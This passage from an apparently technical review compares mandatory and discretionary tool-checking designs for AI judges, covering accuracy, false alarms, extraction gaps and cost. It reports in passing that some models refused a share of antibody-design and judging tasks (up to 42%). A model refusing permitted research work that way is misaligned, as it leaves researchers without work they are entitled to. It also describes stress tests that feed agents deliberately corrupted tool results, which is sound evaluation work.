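Current judges can be much more reliable when a tool measures exactly what they have to judge. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) asked language models to change a few amino acids in an antibody. They then had six models judge whether each new sequence met the requirements in its brief. One requirement was that tyrosine and serine make up at least 25% of the loops that bind the target. Another was that two newly added cysteines be close enough to bond in the predicted structure. The judges had tools for counting amino acids, numbering positions and predicting structures, and the researchers checked the judges' verdicts against deterministic programs.

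Each judge received 1,900 items, where an item is one requirement applied to one sequence. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 12% of its cases, and the scores exclude those. All six judges caught every violation in the cases they judged, so D was 1. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra also raised no false alarms, but about one in 18 of GPT-5.6 Luna's flags was wrong.

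These judges had only partial discretion. Their prompt told them to "Ground every verdict in a tool call" and to give numerical evidence for it, so they could choose which tools to call and how often, but not whether to check. The study is therefore better evidence for a hybrid, in which the prompt requires checks, than for full discretion. It suggests that current models can follow such a rule very reliably. If so, software that blocks unchecked verdicts would add little on tasks like these.

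Alpman and colleagues also counted surplus calls, those beyond the minimum that the deterministic programs needed. They describe the average surplus as small for most judges. Some calls repeated a measurement the judge already had, some could have been combined, and some used a tool the task didn't require. The main cause varied by model. Together with the perfect detection rates, these results suggest that the judges made a few unnecessary calls but didn't skip any they needed.

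The models that designed the sequences had somewhat more freedom, because their prompt advised them to check their work with the tools but didn't require a tool call for each requirement. Working from the brief alone, they averaged about 7 to 12 tool calls per run. Between 98% and 100% of their sequences met every requirement, compared with 73% to 87% without tools. These figures also leave out refusals, which reached 42% for one model. By contrast, GPT-4o gained nothing when Findeis and colleagues gave it optional tools for judging, so models may have become better at using tools without being forced. But designing a sequence is a different task from judging one, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

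The antibody tasks were also unusually easy to check. Alpman and colleagues chose requirements that a program could measure, and no sequence came with text written to mislead the judge. The judges and the programs worked from the same kinds of measurement, including predicted structures. Their agreement shows the judges applied the measurements correctly, but a predicted structure could still differ from the real protein's.

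Web search is a much less reliable tool, and a mandatory check can miss most errors if it finds the wrong pages. Pavlíček and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model check 66 real-world claims that the AVeriTeC benchmark labels as refuted, with one retrieval for each claim. The model refuted 42 of them (64%) when it searched evidence written by human annotators, but only 20 (30%) when it searched archived web pages. It checked every claim both times, so q was 1 and only d changed. The d of 0.9 in the example at the start of the section is therefore high for mandatory pipelines that depend on search.

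### Claims that never reach the list

The formula so far holds only if a mandatory pipeline extracts every false claim. If it extracts only a share e of them, its detection rate is e·d. With d = 0.9, the pipeline does no better than the judge that catches 66% once e falls to 0.73. This comparison applies only to a discretionary judge that reads the whole answer. FIRE receives its claims from another system, so a claim that system omits goes unchecked, just as an omitted claim does in SAFE.

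Coverage, one of three tests of claim extraction in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), requires the extracted claims to capture all the verifiable information in a text and no unverifiable statements. Here "extraction coverage" means the share of claims that are extracted, not the share that the judge checks.

Published scores give only a rough idea of extraction coverage. *EAVer* reports an F1 score that combines the share of reference claims a system found with the share of its own claims that matched the reference list:

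| System | VeriFastScore test set | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| VeriScore | 77.5% | 46.6% |
| VeriFastScore pipeline | 81.3% | 46.1% |
| EAVer | 81.5% | 74.2% |

Surplus claims also lower a system's score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the system missed many claims. The researchers think that most of the older pipelines did badly on FaStFact-Bench because they split the text too finely or repeated claims. An F1 score of F means that a system found at least F / (2 − F) of the reference claims, and more if its list included surplus claims. This minimum is 59% for EAVer on FaStFact-Bench and 40% for SAFE. The true figures could be much higher, and they are harder to estimate because the matching rule compares wording and can miss a correct paraphrase.

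Song and colleagues found more direct evidence of loss at one step. In their test, SAFE's relevance filter wrongly discarded about 6% of all the claims it received. If it discards false claims at the same rate, it lowers a detection rate of 0.90 to about 0.84.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged the claim lists of four methods, covering 429 sentences in total. FActScore's lists were about as complete as those of VeriScore and the researchers' own method, but they achieved this with many overlapping claims. Splitting a text more finely can prevent facts from being missed, but it requires more checks.

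Discretion can also do harm at the splitting stage. Magomere and colleagues tested DyDecomp, which learns when to split a text from the verifier's confidence. It split long chatbot answers into only 1.7 pieces on average. On BingChat, a set of answers from Microsoft Copilot, it recognised 93.7% of the supported answers but only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. The researchers' own method, which always divides the text into sentences first, extracted about 31 claims per answer and recognised 61.1% of the supported answers and 50.0% of the unsupported ones. The two systems also used different models, so the splitting may not explain the whole gap. Their explanation is that an unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a search for the whole answer seldom finds evidence against the false part.

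This failure would not be visible from an overall score alone. DyDecomp's F1 score on BingChat was 67.6%, against 59.2% for the method that caught six times as many unsupported answers. The paper calls this score macro-F1, which normally gives both classes equal weight, but with DyDecomp's detection rate of 8.0%, an equally weighted score could not exceed 56%. The reported score probably gives more weight to the larger class.

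Implied claims are harder to extract because the reader infers them. Suppose the savings answer correctly says that the account pays 4% and a rival pays 3%, but doesn't mention that the 4% lasts for only three months. Readers will conclude that they would earn more with this account over ten years, which may be false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* requires extracted claims to be true whenever the source text is true. An extractor that follows this rule has to leave out the readers' conclusion, because it can be false even when the stated rates are correct. The extractor also can't find the three-month limit, because it isn't in the answer.

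A discretionary judge could find the limit by looking up the account's terms, but only if it chooses to. Designers could help either kind of judge by also listing what a good answer must contain, much as *FineVerify* turns a question into requirements. For a savings account, the list might include how long the rate lasts, any fees, and the limits on withdrawals. The tests of SAFE, FIRE and EAVer score only stated claims, so they give no evidence about which design catches more omissions.

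### An experiment that could settle the point

None of these studies measures how many errors a current judge misses because it chose not to check. Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of requiring a search, but they tested only a 2024 model on 159 false claims. *EAVer* isolated that effect in one specially trained judge. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports accuracy for its FIRE-style agent but no detection rate, and that agent always started with some retrieved evidence.

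A better experiment would give the same model the same claims and tools under two conditions, one in which the judge chooses its checks and one in which software requires a check on every claim. Researchers would then take the false claims that the judge chose not to check and count how many more of them it caught when checks were required. Suppose there are 1,000 false claims and the judge skips 600. If it catches 420 of those by reading and 480 when it has to check them, it misses 60 more errors when it can choose, or 6% of all the false claims. The same comparison on the true claims would show how many false alarms skipping avoided.

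The claims should include some that the model confidently gets wrong, because these determine whether its doubts are useful. Researchers could find them by first running the model without tools. They should also report results separately for calculations, quotations and facts that need a web search, because d differs so much between tools. They could measure what extraction loses by running each design once with a complete, human-compiled list of claims and once with only the original answer. Some answers should contain misleading omissions.

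The sample would have to be much larger than in earlier tests. Detecting a rise from 0.74 to 0.78 with 80% probability takes about 1,800 false claims per design if each design judges different claims. If both judge the same claims and disagree on a tenth of them, about 500 are enough. Each condition would also need several runs. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests with the model's randomness turned off, 20 verdicts still changed, so ordinary variation in a single run could look like an effect of the design.

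## Does running more checks make the verdict more accurate?

Every check of a true claim can produce a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of true claims checked. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of the true claims it checks, an answer with 30 claims, all of them true, has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.97³⁰) of at least one false alarm. The chance is 14% with five true claims and 95% with 100. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If they cluster, for example because the judge misreads a page that bears on several claims, fewer answers get a false alarm, but those answers get more of them.

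For a judge that relies on web search, wrongly flagging 3% of true claims would be a good rate. FIRE wrongly flagged 16% when search was optional. At that rate, an answer with only five true claims has a 58% chance of getting at least one wrong flag.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system turns flags into a verdict. An all-or-nothing verdict rejects an answer if any claim is flagged, so at a false-alarm rate of 3% it would reject 60% of flawless 30-claim answers. Averaging over the claims does less harm, since a flawless answer scores about 0.97 instead of 1. If two chatbots write answers of similar length, they lose about the same amount and the comparison stays fair. But one false claim among 30 lowers the expected score by only about 0.03, which is no more than the random variation that false alarms cause between flawless answers. Average scores can therefore rank chatbots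 over many answers, but they are a poor way to find the one answer that contains a mistake.

The next table shows how running more checks affects an all-or-nothing verdict. It assumes that every answer has 30 claims, half of the answers are flawless, and the other half each contain one false claim. A check catches a false claim 90% of the time, and the judge passes any claim it doesn't check.

| Claims checked | False-alarm rate | Flawless answers accepted | Faulty answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
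|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3% | 40% | 96% | 68% |
| 10 at random | 3% | 74% | 48% | 61% |
| 10, including any false claim | 3% | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| All 30 | 0.5% | 86% | 91% | 89% |

Checking every claim gives better verdicts than checking ten at random, but checking ten gives better verdicts than checking thirty if the judge can identify where the error is likely to be. A more reliable tool improves verdicts more than either approach. Some of the correct rejections in the table also result from mistaken flags. In the second row, the judge finds the false claim in only 30% of the faulty answers and rejects another 18% because it wrongly flags a true claim.

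### When a check is worth running

The same trade-off applies to a single claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, d the detection rate of the check, and f its false-alarm rate. If the judge would otherwise accept the claim, the check corrects a wrong label with probability p·d and spoils a correct one with probability (1 − p)·f. When both mistakes are equally bad, the check improves accuracy if

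p·d > (1 − p)·f, which is the same as p > f / (d + f).

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.03, the check is worth running on any claim with more than about a 3% chance of being false. The threshold can be much higher for real searches, such as FIRE with one required search, where d was 0.78, f was 0.19 and the threshold is about 20%. In Xie and colleagues' test, 25% of the claims were false, so searching for all of them produced more correct labels than accepting them all. For a chatbot that gets only 5% of its claims wrong, the same searches would introduce more errors than they corrected.

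The threshold drops if a missed error matters more than a false alarm. If it matters ten times as much, the threshold falls from 20% to about 2%, and searching for nearly everything makes sense again. The threshold is also close to zero for a calculator, because a correct program almost never rejects a correct sum. This supports the hybrid's rule for arithmetic regardless of how well the judge knows its own weaknesses, whereas a discretionary judge has to estimate p.

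### Giving harmful claims more weight

Designers can also reduce the damage from false alarms by changing how much each flag counts. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, did this for answers to veterinary questions that cite short excerpts from research articles. Their pipeline splits each passage into claims and asks a model whether the cited excerpts support each one. The model also rates how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). The score is

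S = 1 − Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢᵖ,

where vᵢ is 1 if the excerpts support claim i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the harm rating. The exponent p is 2.426 (and has nothing to do with the probability p above). With this value, one claim rated 5 weighs as much as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 together.

Someone adapting the scale to the savings answer might rate the interest figure 5, the quotation and the snippet 2 each, and the founding year 1. Correctly flagging the interest figure would then lower the score to 0.19, while wrongly flagging the founding year would lower it only to 0.98. A plain average would give 0.75 in both cases.

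The evidence that this weighting improves scores is mixed. Kartáč and colleagues compared their scores with scores computed from labels by veterinary students and practitioners. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, weighting raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74 when the score was the sum of unsupported harm, not divided by the total. For the divided score given above, support labels without harm ratings did slightly better. The annotators also agreed less about harm than about support, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.46 for harm and 0.62 for support, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

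When the same model gave each passage one overall risk score without splitting it into claims, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.46, against 0.76 for the full pipeline. The comparison favors the pipeline, so it is weaker evidence for checking claims separately than it appears. The experts labeled claims rather than scoring whole passages, and Kartáč and colleagues computed the reference scores from those labels with the same formula the pipeline uses.

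### Whether splitting a claim helps

Running more checks usually means splitting the text more finely, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether that makes verdicts better. In 2024, *MiniCheck*, the paper that introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, concluded that models could check facts well without decomposing the text. *Decomposition Dilemmas*, from the same year, found that the effect depends on how the text is split and how evidence is assigned to the parts. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) summarise this dispute and try to explain it in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*.

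The study used 399 complicated rumours from Twitter, each linked to news articles published around the time of the event. A model split the rumours into 1,169 parts, which people then reviewed. Annotators marked the sentences relevant to each part and labelled the part true, false or unverified. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then judged each whole rumour under several conditions. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

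| What Qwen3-14B received with the rumour | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no splitting | 0.564 |
| Parts, with all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| Parts, each with its own matched evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts, repeated evidence and the annotators' labels | 0.587 |
| Parts, matched evidence and the annotators' labels | 0.627 |

The last row shows the paper's main positive result, a gain of about 0.06. In that condition, the model corrected about two mistakes for every new one it made, but it had been given the correct label for each part of the rumour, which a working fact-checker wouldn't have. With matched evidence and no labels, splitting the rumour did slightly worse than leaving it whole.

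The main negative result comes from MMM-Fact, a collection of claims from many fields with several sources each. Splitting those claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. The model had neither matched evidence nor labels in this test, so the difference between this loss of about 0.07 and the gain of 0.06 can't be attributed to evidence fit alone. On COVID-Fact, a set of claims about the pandemic, the loss was 0.01 and could have been due to chance.

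A more realistic test used labels that Qwen3-14B had predicted for each part. The score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These two runs apparently used only about a fifth of the data, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, but the gap between the two is large. Repeated evidence probably scored lower because the model relies on the predicted labels when it has to search a long block of text for the relevant sentence, and many of those labels were wrong (macro-F1 on the individual parts was only 0.57).

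Akhter and colleagues also argue that a system should label a part "unverified" when in doubt because a wrong label does more damage. They compared Qwen3-14B with a smaller network that chose "unverified" more than twice as often. With matched evidence, the smaller network's labels led to a score of 0.584, close to Qwen3-14B's 0.596, even though it labelled the parts less accurately. That fits their argument, but the smaller network's scores varied too much between runs to establish it. The smaller network also recognised only 4% of the false parts, so it would be a poor choice for anyone worried about missed errors.

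These results count mainly against mandatory pipelines that retrieve evidence once and apply it to every claim. SAFE instead searches for evidence specific to each fact, although a search can return the wrong pages. A discretionary judge can leave a sentence whole when its parts make sense only together, but it faces the same problem if it splits the sentence. The study tested only one fairly small model, which received all the parts in a single prompt, so a stronger judge that handles each part separately might do better.

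Splitting itself seems to be a smaller problem for current models. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 passages that Gemini 3 Flash had split and found faults in 11 (9%). Five slightly changed the meaning, three were not fully split, two left it unclear what a word such as "it" referred to, and one contained uninformative claims. None omitted or invented a claim. Correcting the faults moved the scores of those 11 passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Splitting was easier here because most passages were about one sentence long and the model had the preceding text. Faults could still affect an all-or-nothing verdict, because an answer with ten such passages would have about a 62% chance of containing at least one, though most might be too small to change a label.

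### Records with gaps

A required lookup can also make a judge less accurate than reading alone. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. An answer can quote an RFC correctly and still be wrong because a newer RFC has replaced it. The publisher keeps an exact index of replacements, so the researchers knew which citations were out of date.

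The researchers wrote 48 answers that each cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and asked four models to judge them. Every judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, after the researchers had removed sentences that stated the replacement. In some conditions, the judges also saw the result of a lookup in a record of replacements. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

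With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so the lookup reported the 24 documents they had replaced as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
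|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 outdated citations by reading alone and only one when it also had the faulty lookup. The other three judges also caught fewer with the lookup, and none caught any new ones. The result was the same when the researchers deleted a second random half of the record, which overlapped with the first. In most of the missed cases the judge passed the answer without comment, although the evidence against it was in the prompt.

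The wording of the lookup made little difference, as even the accurate "No replacement recorded" restored few of the lost catches. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete worked much better for three of them, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered only five of its 13 catches.

The warning also brought back false alarms. The researchers included 48 correct answers citing an older RFC that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these when it had only the texts, none when it also had the faulty record, and eight again when the warning was added. The record was right about all of these documents, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case should still have avoided the false alarms. Shah and colleagues suggest that the warning led the judges to rely on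 the texts instead of the record.

These counts give a rough estimate of how complete a record must be to help a judge find outdated citations. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 from the texts alone. With the record, it caught every citation whose replacement was listed but only 9 of the 24 whose replacement was missing. It would therefore catch fewer with the record than without it if more than about 7% of the replacements were missing. The threshold is about 11% for Gemini and roughly a third for Claude and Gemma, which caught fewer citations from the texts alone. These estimates come from small samples and don't account for the false alarms that the record prevents.

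The result counts against any mandatory pipeline that relies on one incomplete database and treats a missing entry as a sign that nothing is wrong. It also weakens the case for discretion, because these judges had the texts and were free to disagree with the record but usually didn't, though a discretionary judge might have skipped the lookup. In an extra test, Shah and colleagues gave the judges a way to report that the record and the texts conflicted. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 citations, but Claude never did and the other two rarely did. At least for Gemini, some of the failure to disagree came from a reply format that had no way to report a conflict.

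A designer could avoid the problem by asking the judge for a verdict from the texts before it sees the record, then flagging a citation if either the texts or the record show a replacement. Nobody has tested this, but the counts suggest that it would have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations for both Gemini and GPT-5.5. It would also keep all the false alarms those judges raise from the texts alone, which was six of the 48 updated documents for Gemini and eight for GPT-5.5. It would probably work less well for contracts, because an amendment may look nothing like the original, whereas a new RFC often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces.

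### Checks that repeat the same mistake

Running a check again doesn't help if the second result has the same fault. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied this in data-analysis agents, which depend on tools as AI judges do. After a tool ran successfully, their software changed the result before the agent saw it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The source table stayed correct, so the agent could have checked it again. In tests with a GPT model on 118 tasks, the false results lowered success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

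If the software corrupted only one result, a second attempt usually solved the problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate rose from 89% to 100% when the agent did each task twice and returned the second answer. When later results could also be corrupted, agents checked and still gave the false answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those runs, every relevant follow-up check had also returned a corrupted result. In a smaller experiment that controlled the second set of evidence, retries got all 48 answers right when that evidence was clean and none right when it was corrupted.

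If an AI judge runs five searches that all lead to copies of the same mistaken article, it has in effect made one check. A fixed procedure can guard against this by requiring different kinds of sources, and a judge that chooses its own checks can notice when its sources agree too closely. Either safeguard can fail, so the number of tool calls is a poor measure of thoroughness in both designs.

### Judges that act on files and websites

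Some verdicts depend on facts that a judge can't learn by reading alone, such as whether an agent really changed a file. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 tasks of this kind and 516 records of agents attempting them. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files or databases, and editing office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions so the judge can inspect the result as the agent left it.

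In one example, an answer gave 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools replied that it couldn't confirm the date. A judge with a browser opened the report's page, found 19 September 2025, and rejected the answer.

The judges with tools decided when and how to use them. Their F1 averaged 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than that of judges without tools. Shi and colleagues could afford to test only two models this way, GPT-5 mini with little reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger judges may do better. The gain supports giving a judge tools and letting it choose, but the benchmark doesn't compare this with a fixed list of checks. It also includes tasks chosen because they need outside evidence, where judges without tools are weakest.

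Li, Zheng and colleagues (*WebDevJudge*, 2025) got a less favorable result on websites. They gathered 654 pairs of websites, each pair built to the same request, and experts with software backgrounds decided which site in each pair was better or called a tie. The agentic judge followed a fixed sequence. It took a list of tests for the request, had an agent try them by clicking through each site, and summarized the results. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 60.6% of the pairs. Judges that saw only the code, or the code and a screenshot, reached up to 63.9% when grading each site separately and up to 70.3% when comparing the two directly. A human comparing the sites reached 84.6%.

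It is fairer to compare the agentic judge with judges that graded each site separately, since it also examined one site at a time. It did better than 15 of the 17 that graded this way without interaction, though it used a different model from any of them. Comparing sites directly apparently made a bigger difference than clicking through them.

Li and colleagues blame errors that build up between planning and acting. A judge that only reads the code tends to credit features that don't work. An agent may instead fail to operate a working feature and report it as missing, a false alarm caused by the check itself. If a site passes its tests only when the agent clicks the right button, more tests give the agent more chances to fail.

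More kinds of test still helped within the same workflow. Agreement was 55.7% with only the tests of how a site behaves, and adding tests of its appearance and purpose raised it to 60.6%. Part of that gain may come from fewer ties, because two sites are less likely to pass the same share of a longer list of tests.

The two benchmarks differ in what a check can settle. A judge can usually query a database without trouble to see whether it contains the required row. Deciding which of two websites is better takes many small judgments, and testing a website takes a series of actions that can go wrong. *WebDevJudge* is therefore evidence against mandatory plans when the checks are unreliable, although its agent and judges date from 2025 and newer models may operate websites better. Neither benchmark shows whether the judge's freedom to choose its checks made a difference, because the designs also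 differ in their models, tools and tasks.

### Choosing between two fixed answers

You et al. compared agentic judges with ordinary ones on three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two responses. They took some scores from earlier papers and ran published code to get the rest. The last three systems in the table are reward models that write out their reasoning but don't use tools.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
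|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| RewardAgent | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Think-RM | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

You et al. conclude that agentic judges are not uniformly better. Only TIR-Judge clearly beats the reasoning models on RM-Bench, and on JudgeBench two of those models score slightly higher. The systems run on different models, which affects their scores a great deal. RewardAgent scores 51.9% on JudgeBench in this comparison, where small models do its checks, but 68.2% in Peng et al.'s version with GPT-4o mini. The label "agentic" also covers more than tool use. Multi-Agent Verification, for example, has several verifiers each approve or reject one aspect of a response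 and adds up the approvals.

Two of the scores on JudgeBench are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. This may be because a system that grades each response separately can give both the same grade and so pick no winner.

Fixed pairs are a poor test of whether a judge can find evidence, partly because a judge can choose correctly without finding the error. If it finds the deciding error in a share r of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. When better checks raise r from 0.4 to 0.6, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, only half as much. A judge that computed the interest also gets the same credit as one that preferred the tidier answer, as long as both pick the response that says $1,480.

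An error that appears in both responses doesn't change the score. Many of the items also concern mathematics, programming or reasoning, where a judge can often reach a verdict from the text alone. As You and colleagues note, these benchmarks don't separate the effects of planning, tool use and deciding when to stop. Their table is therefore equally weak evidence against discretion and against mandatory checks. It mainly shows that giving a judge tools doesn't guarantee better choices.

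Long research reports are a harder test, because a claim may depend on several sources and on the text around it. *DeepFact* reports that its own verifier agent was more accurate on such reports than earlier fact-checking systems. This suggests that methods built for short, simple facts don't work well on research reports. It doesn't show that the number of checks explains the higher accuracy, because the verifier also gathers and reads evidence differently.

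### Varying only the number of checks

Most existing studies change several things at once, such as the number of checks, how the judge chooses them and the quality of the evidence. This matters because the benefit of the same tool can depend on the problems, as it did in Findeis and colleagues' mixed results on mathematics.

A clearer experiment would have one current model judge a set of complete answers, half of them flawless and half with a known error. The judge would check none, a third, two thirds or all of the claims. At the two middle levels, the judge would choose which claims to check in some runs, and they would be chosen at random in others. If accuracy rises steadily with random checks, more checking helps by itself. If the judge's choices do no better than random ones, it can't tell which claims are worth checking, and a mandatory pipeline is the safer design. If its choices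 at one third match or beat checking everything, the extra checks don't improve accuracy.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with complete sources, with sources that have known gaps, and with a tool that sometimes returns wrong results. The findings on RFCs suggest that the best number of checks will be lower when the sources have gaps, and that a judge may not notice the gaps without a warning. The researchers should also report both accept-or-reject verdicts and averages, because the best design for ranking chatbots could be unusable for approving single answers.

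A study would need about 1,300 answers per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct verdicts from 68% to 73%. It would need about 470 if both designs judged the same answers and disagreed on 15% of them.

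## What the designs cost

A judge's bill consists mainly of model calls and tool calls. The designs differ in how many of each they need, and in how well a developer can predict the total. For one output, the cost C is roughly

- mandatory pipeline: C = E + n·k
- discretionary judge: C = b + N·k
- hybrid judge: C = E + r + R·k + b + N·k

Extracting the claims costs E, n is the number of claims, and each check costs k, including the model call that reads its result. The judge's first reading of the output costs b and ends in either a verdict or a request for a check. Routing costs r, and R is the number of required checks. N, the number of checks the judge chooses, can differ between two runs on the same answer, which makes the total cost harder to predict.

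The next table applies the formulas to the savings answer, using invented prices of 0.5 cents for extraction or a first reading, 1.5 cents for a check by search, and 0.6 cents for a check by program. Software does the hybrid's routing for free.

| Design and run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Mandatory pipeline: three searches, two programs | 6.2¢ |
| Discretionary: one program for the interest and the snippet | 1.1¢ |
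| Discretionary: searches for the year and the quotation | 3.5¢ |
| Discretionary: eight searches | 12.5¢ |
| Hybrid: required checks only | 3.7¢ |
| Hybrid: required checks and a search for the year | 5.2¢ |

The discretionary run at 1.1 cents catches the wrong interest figure, and the one at 3.5 cents misses it.

Long investigations can cost more than the formula suggests, because many agents reread all earlier results each time they call the model. After N checks, the model has read N(N + 1)/2 results, counting repeats. If eight searches each return 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the judge reads 288,000 tokens instead of 64,000. It also has to wait for each result before choosing the next check, whereas a pipeline can work on all its claims at once.

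### FIRE's bill for 559 claims

In 2024, Xie and colleagues recorded the cost of running SAFE and FIRE on their three test sets. The sets already contained individual claims, so the figures exclude the cost of extracting claims from text.

| System | Model | Model cost | Search cost | Total per claim | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 1.66¢ | 4.62 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 0.71¢ | 1.31 |
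| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 0.60¢ | 4.25 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 0.06¢ | 1.25 |

A search cost about $0.00105. FIRE ran about one search per claim with GPT-4o and one for every three claims with GPT-4o-mini, while SAFE ran five per claim. With GPT-4o, SAFE took almost 30 seconds per claim and FIRE took about eight.

The paper's headline result is that FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. Both figures compare FIRE with averages across other pipelines, using the smaller model. SAFE, FacTool and a third pipeline, Factcheck-GPT, averaged $1.07 in model costs, compared with $0.14 for FIRE. SAFE and FacTool averaged $3.30 in search costs, compared with $0.20 for FIRE. Against SAFE alone with GPT-4o, FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 1.9, search costs by a factor of 4.9 and total costs by a factor of 2.3.

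With GPT-4o, SAFE cost $5.32 more than FIRE and caught about five more false claims, or roughly $1.06 per extra claim caught. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE missed more errors, and SAFE caught 12 more false claims than FIRE at an added cost of about 25 cents each. These per-claim costs are rough because the differences in detection are small.

The choice of model can affect cost much more than the choice of design. On the 631 claims used to tune FIRE, o1-preview cost $145.66 and had a detection rate of 75%, while GPT-4o-mini cost $0.19 and reached 74%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 85% for $13.21.

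Human checking costs even more. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than human annotators. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 items. At their reference rate of $49 an hour, that is about $10 per label. The items were long and technical, and two groups labelled each one, so simple facts would cost less to label.

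### Cheaper pipelines

SAFE is expensive, so a discretionary method that costs less than SAFE isn't necessarily cheap. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per response. BAFE, which makes at most one search per fact, was over seven times cheaper and four times faster. That saving is larger than FIRE's with GPT-4o, although the tests differ.

A judge with more discretion can cost more than a pipeline that searches once. Pavlíček and colleagues counted model calls per claim when the evidence was easy to find. The single-search pipeline used 1.0 to 1.1 calls. Letting the model ask for follow-up searches raised this to between 2.1 and 2.5, and an agent that chose all its own operations used 4.3 to 7.2. Neither was more accurate than the single search. Failed runs also cost money, and the agent failed to complete 12 of the 293 claims, compared with five for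 the single search.

Pipelines can also save money by stopping early. *FineVerify* does this and stores results for reuse. Counting both tokens and searches, it cost less than asking the model for one overall score per candidate.

Designers can also limit how many tool calls a discretionary judge makes. TIR-Judge's reward, for example, requires no more than three. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a fact-checker trained with a gentler incentive, in which a correct verdict earns up to 1 point and efficient tool use adds at most 0.15. The designers set a minimum of three searches or page visits so that the model gains nothing by stopping too early, and they reduce the efficiency credit in steps as redundant calls accumulate.

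### Prices in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra cost four times as much, while GPT-6 Luna cost $0.05 and $0.25 at a discounted rate called Flex. OpenAI's web search cost $10 per 1,000 calls, plus the charge for the tokens the model reads. Serper, the search service billed in Xie and colleagues' comparison, costs $0.30 to $1.00 per 1,000 queries, according to CostBench's third-party listing, *All Serper Plans & Pricing*.

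The table shows the cost of one search that returns 8,000 tokens, the number of tokens OpenAI bills per search for two of its older small models. This cost excludes the model's output.

| Model | Reading the results | Total with OpenAI search | Total with Serper at $1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (Flex) | 0.04¢ | 1.04¢ | 0.14¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.6¢ | 2.6¢ | 1.7¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 6.4¢ | 7.4¢ | 6.5¢ |

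With a cheap model, search fees are most of the cost, so skipping a search saves nearly the whole cost of the check. In 2024, search made up 87% of the cost of running SAFE with GPT-4o-mini. With an expensive model, the main cost is reading the search results, so a developer can also save money by shortening the results or giving them to a cheaper model.

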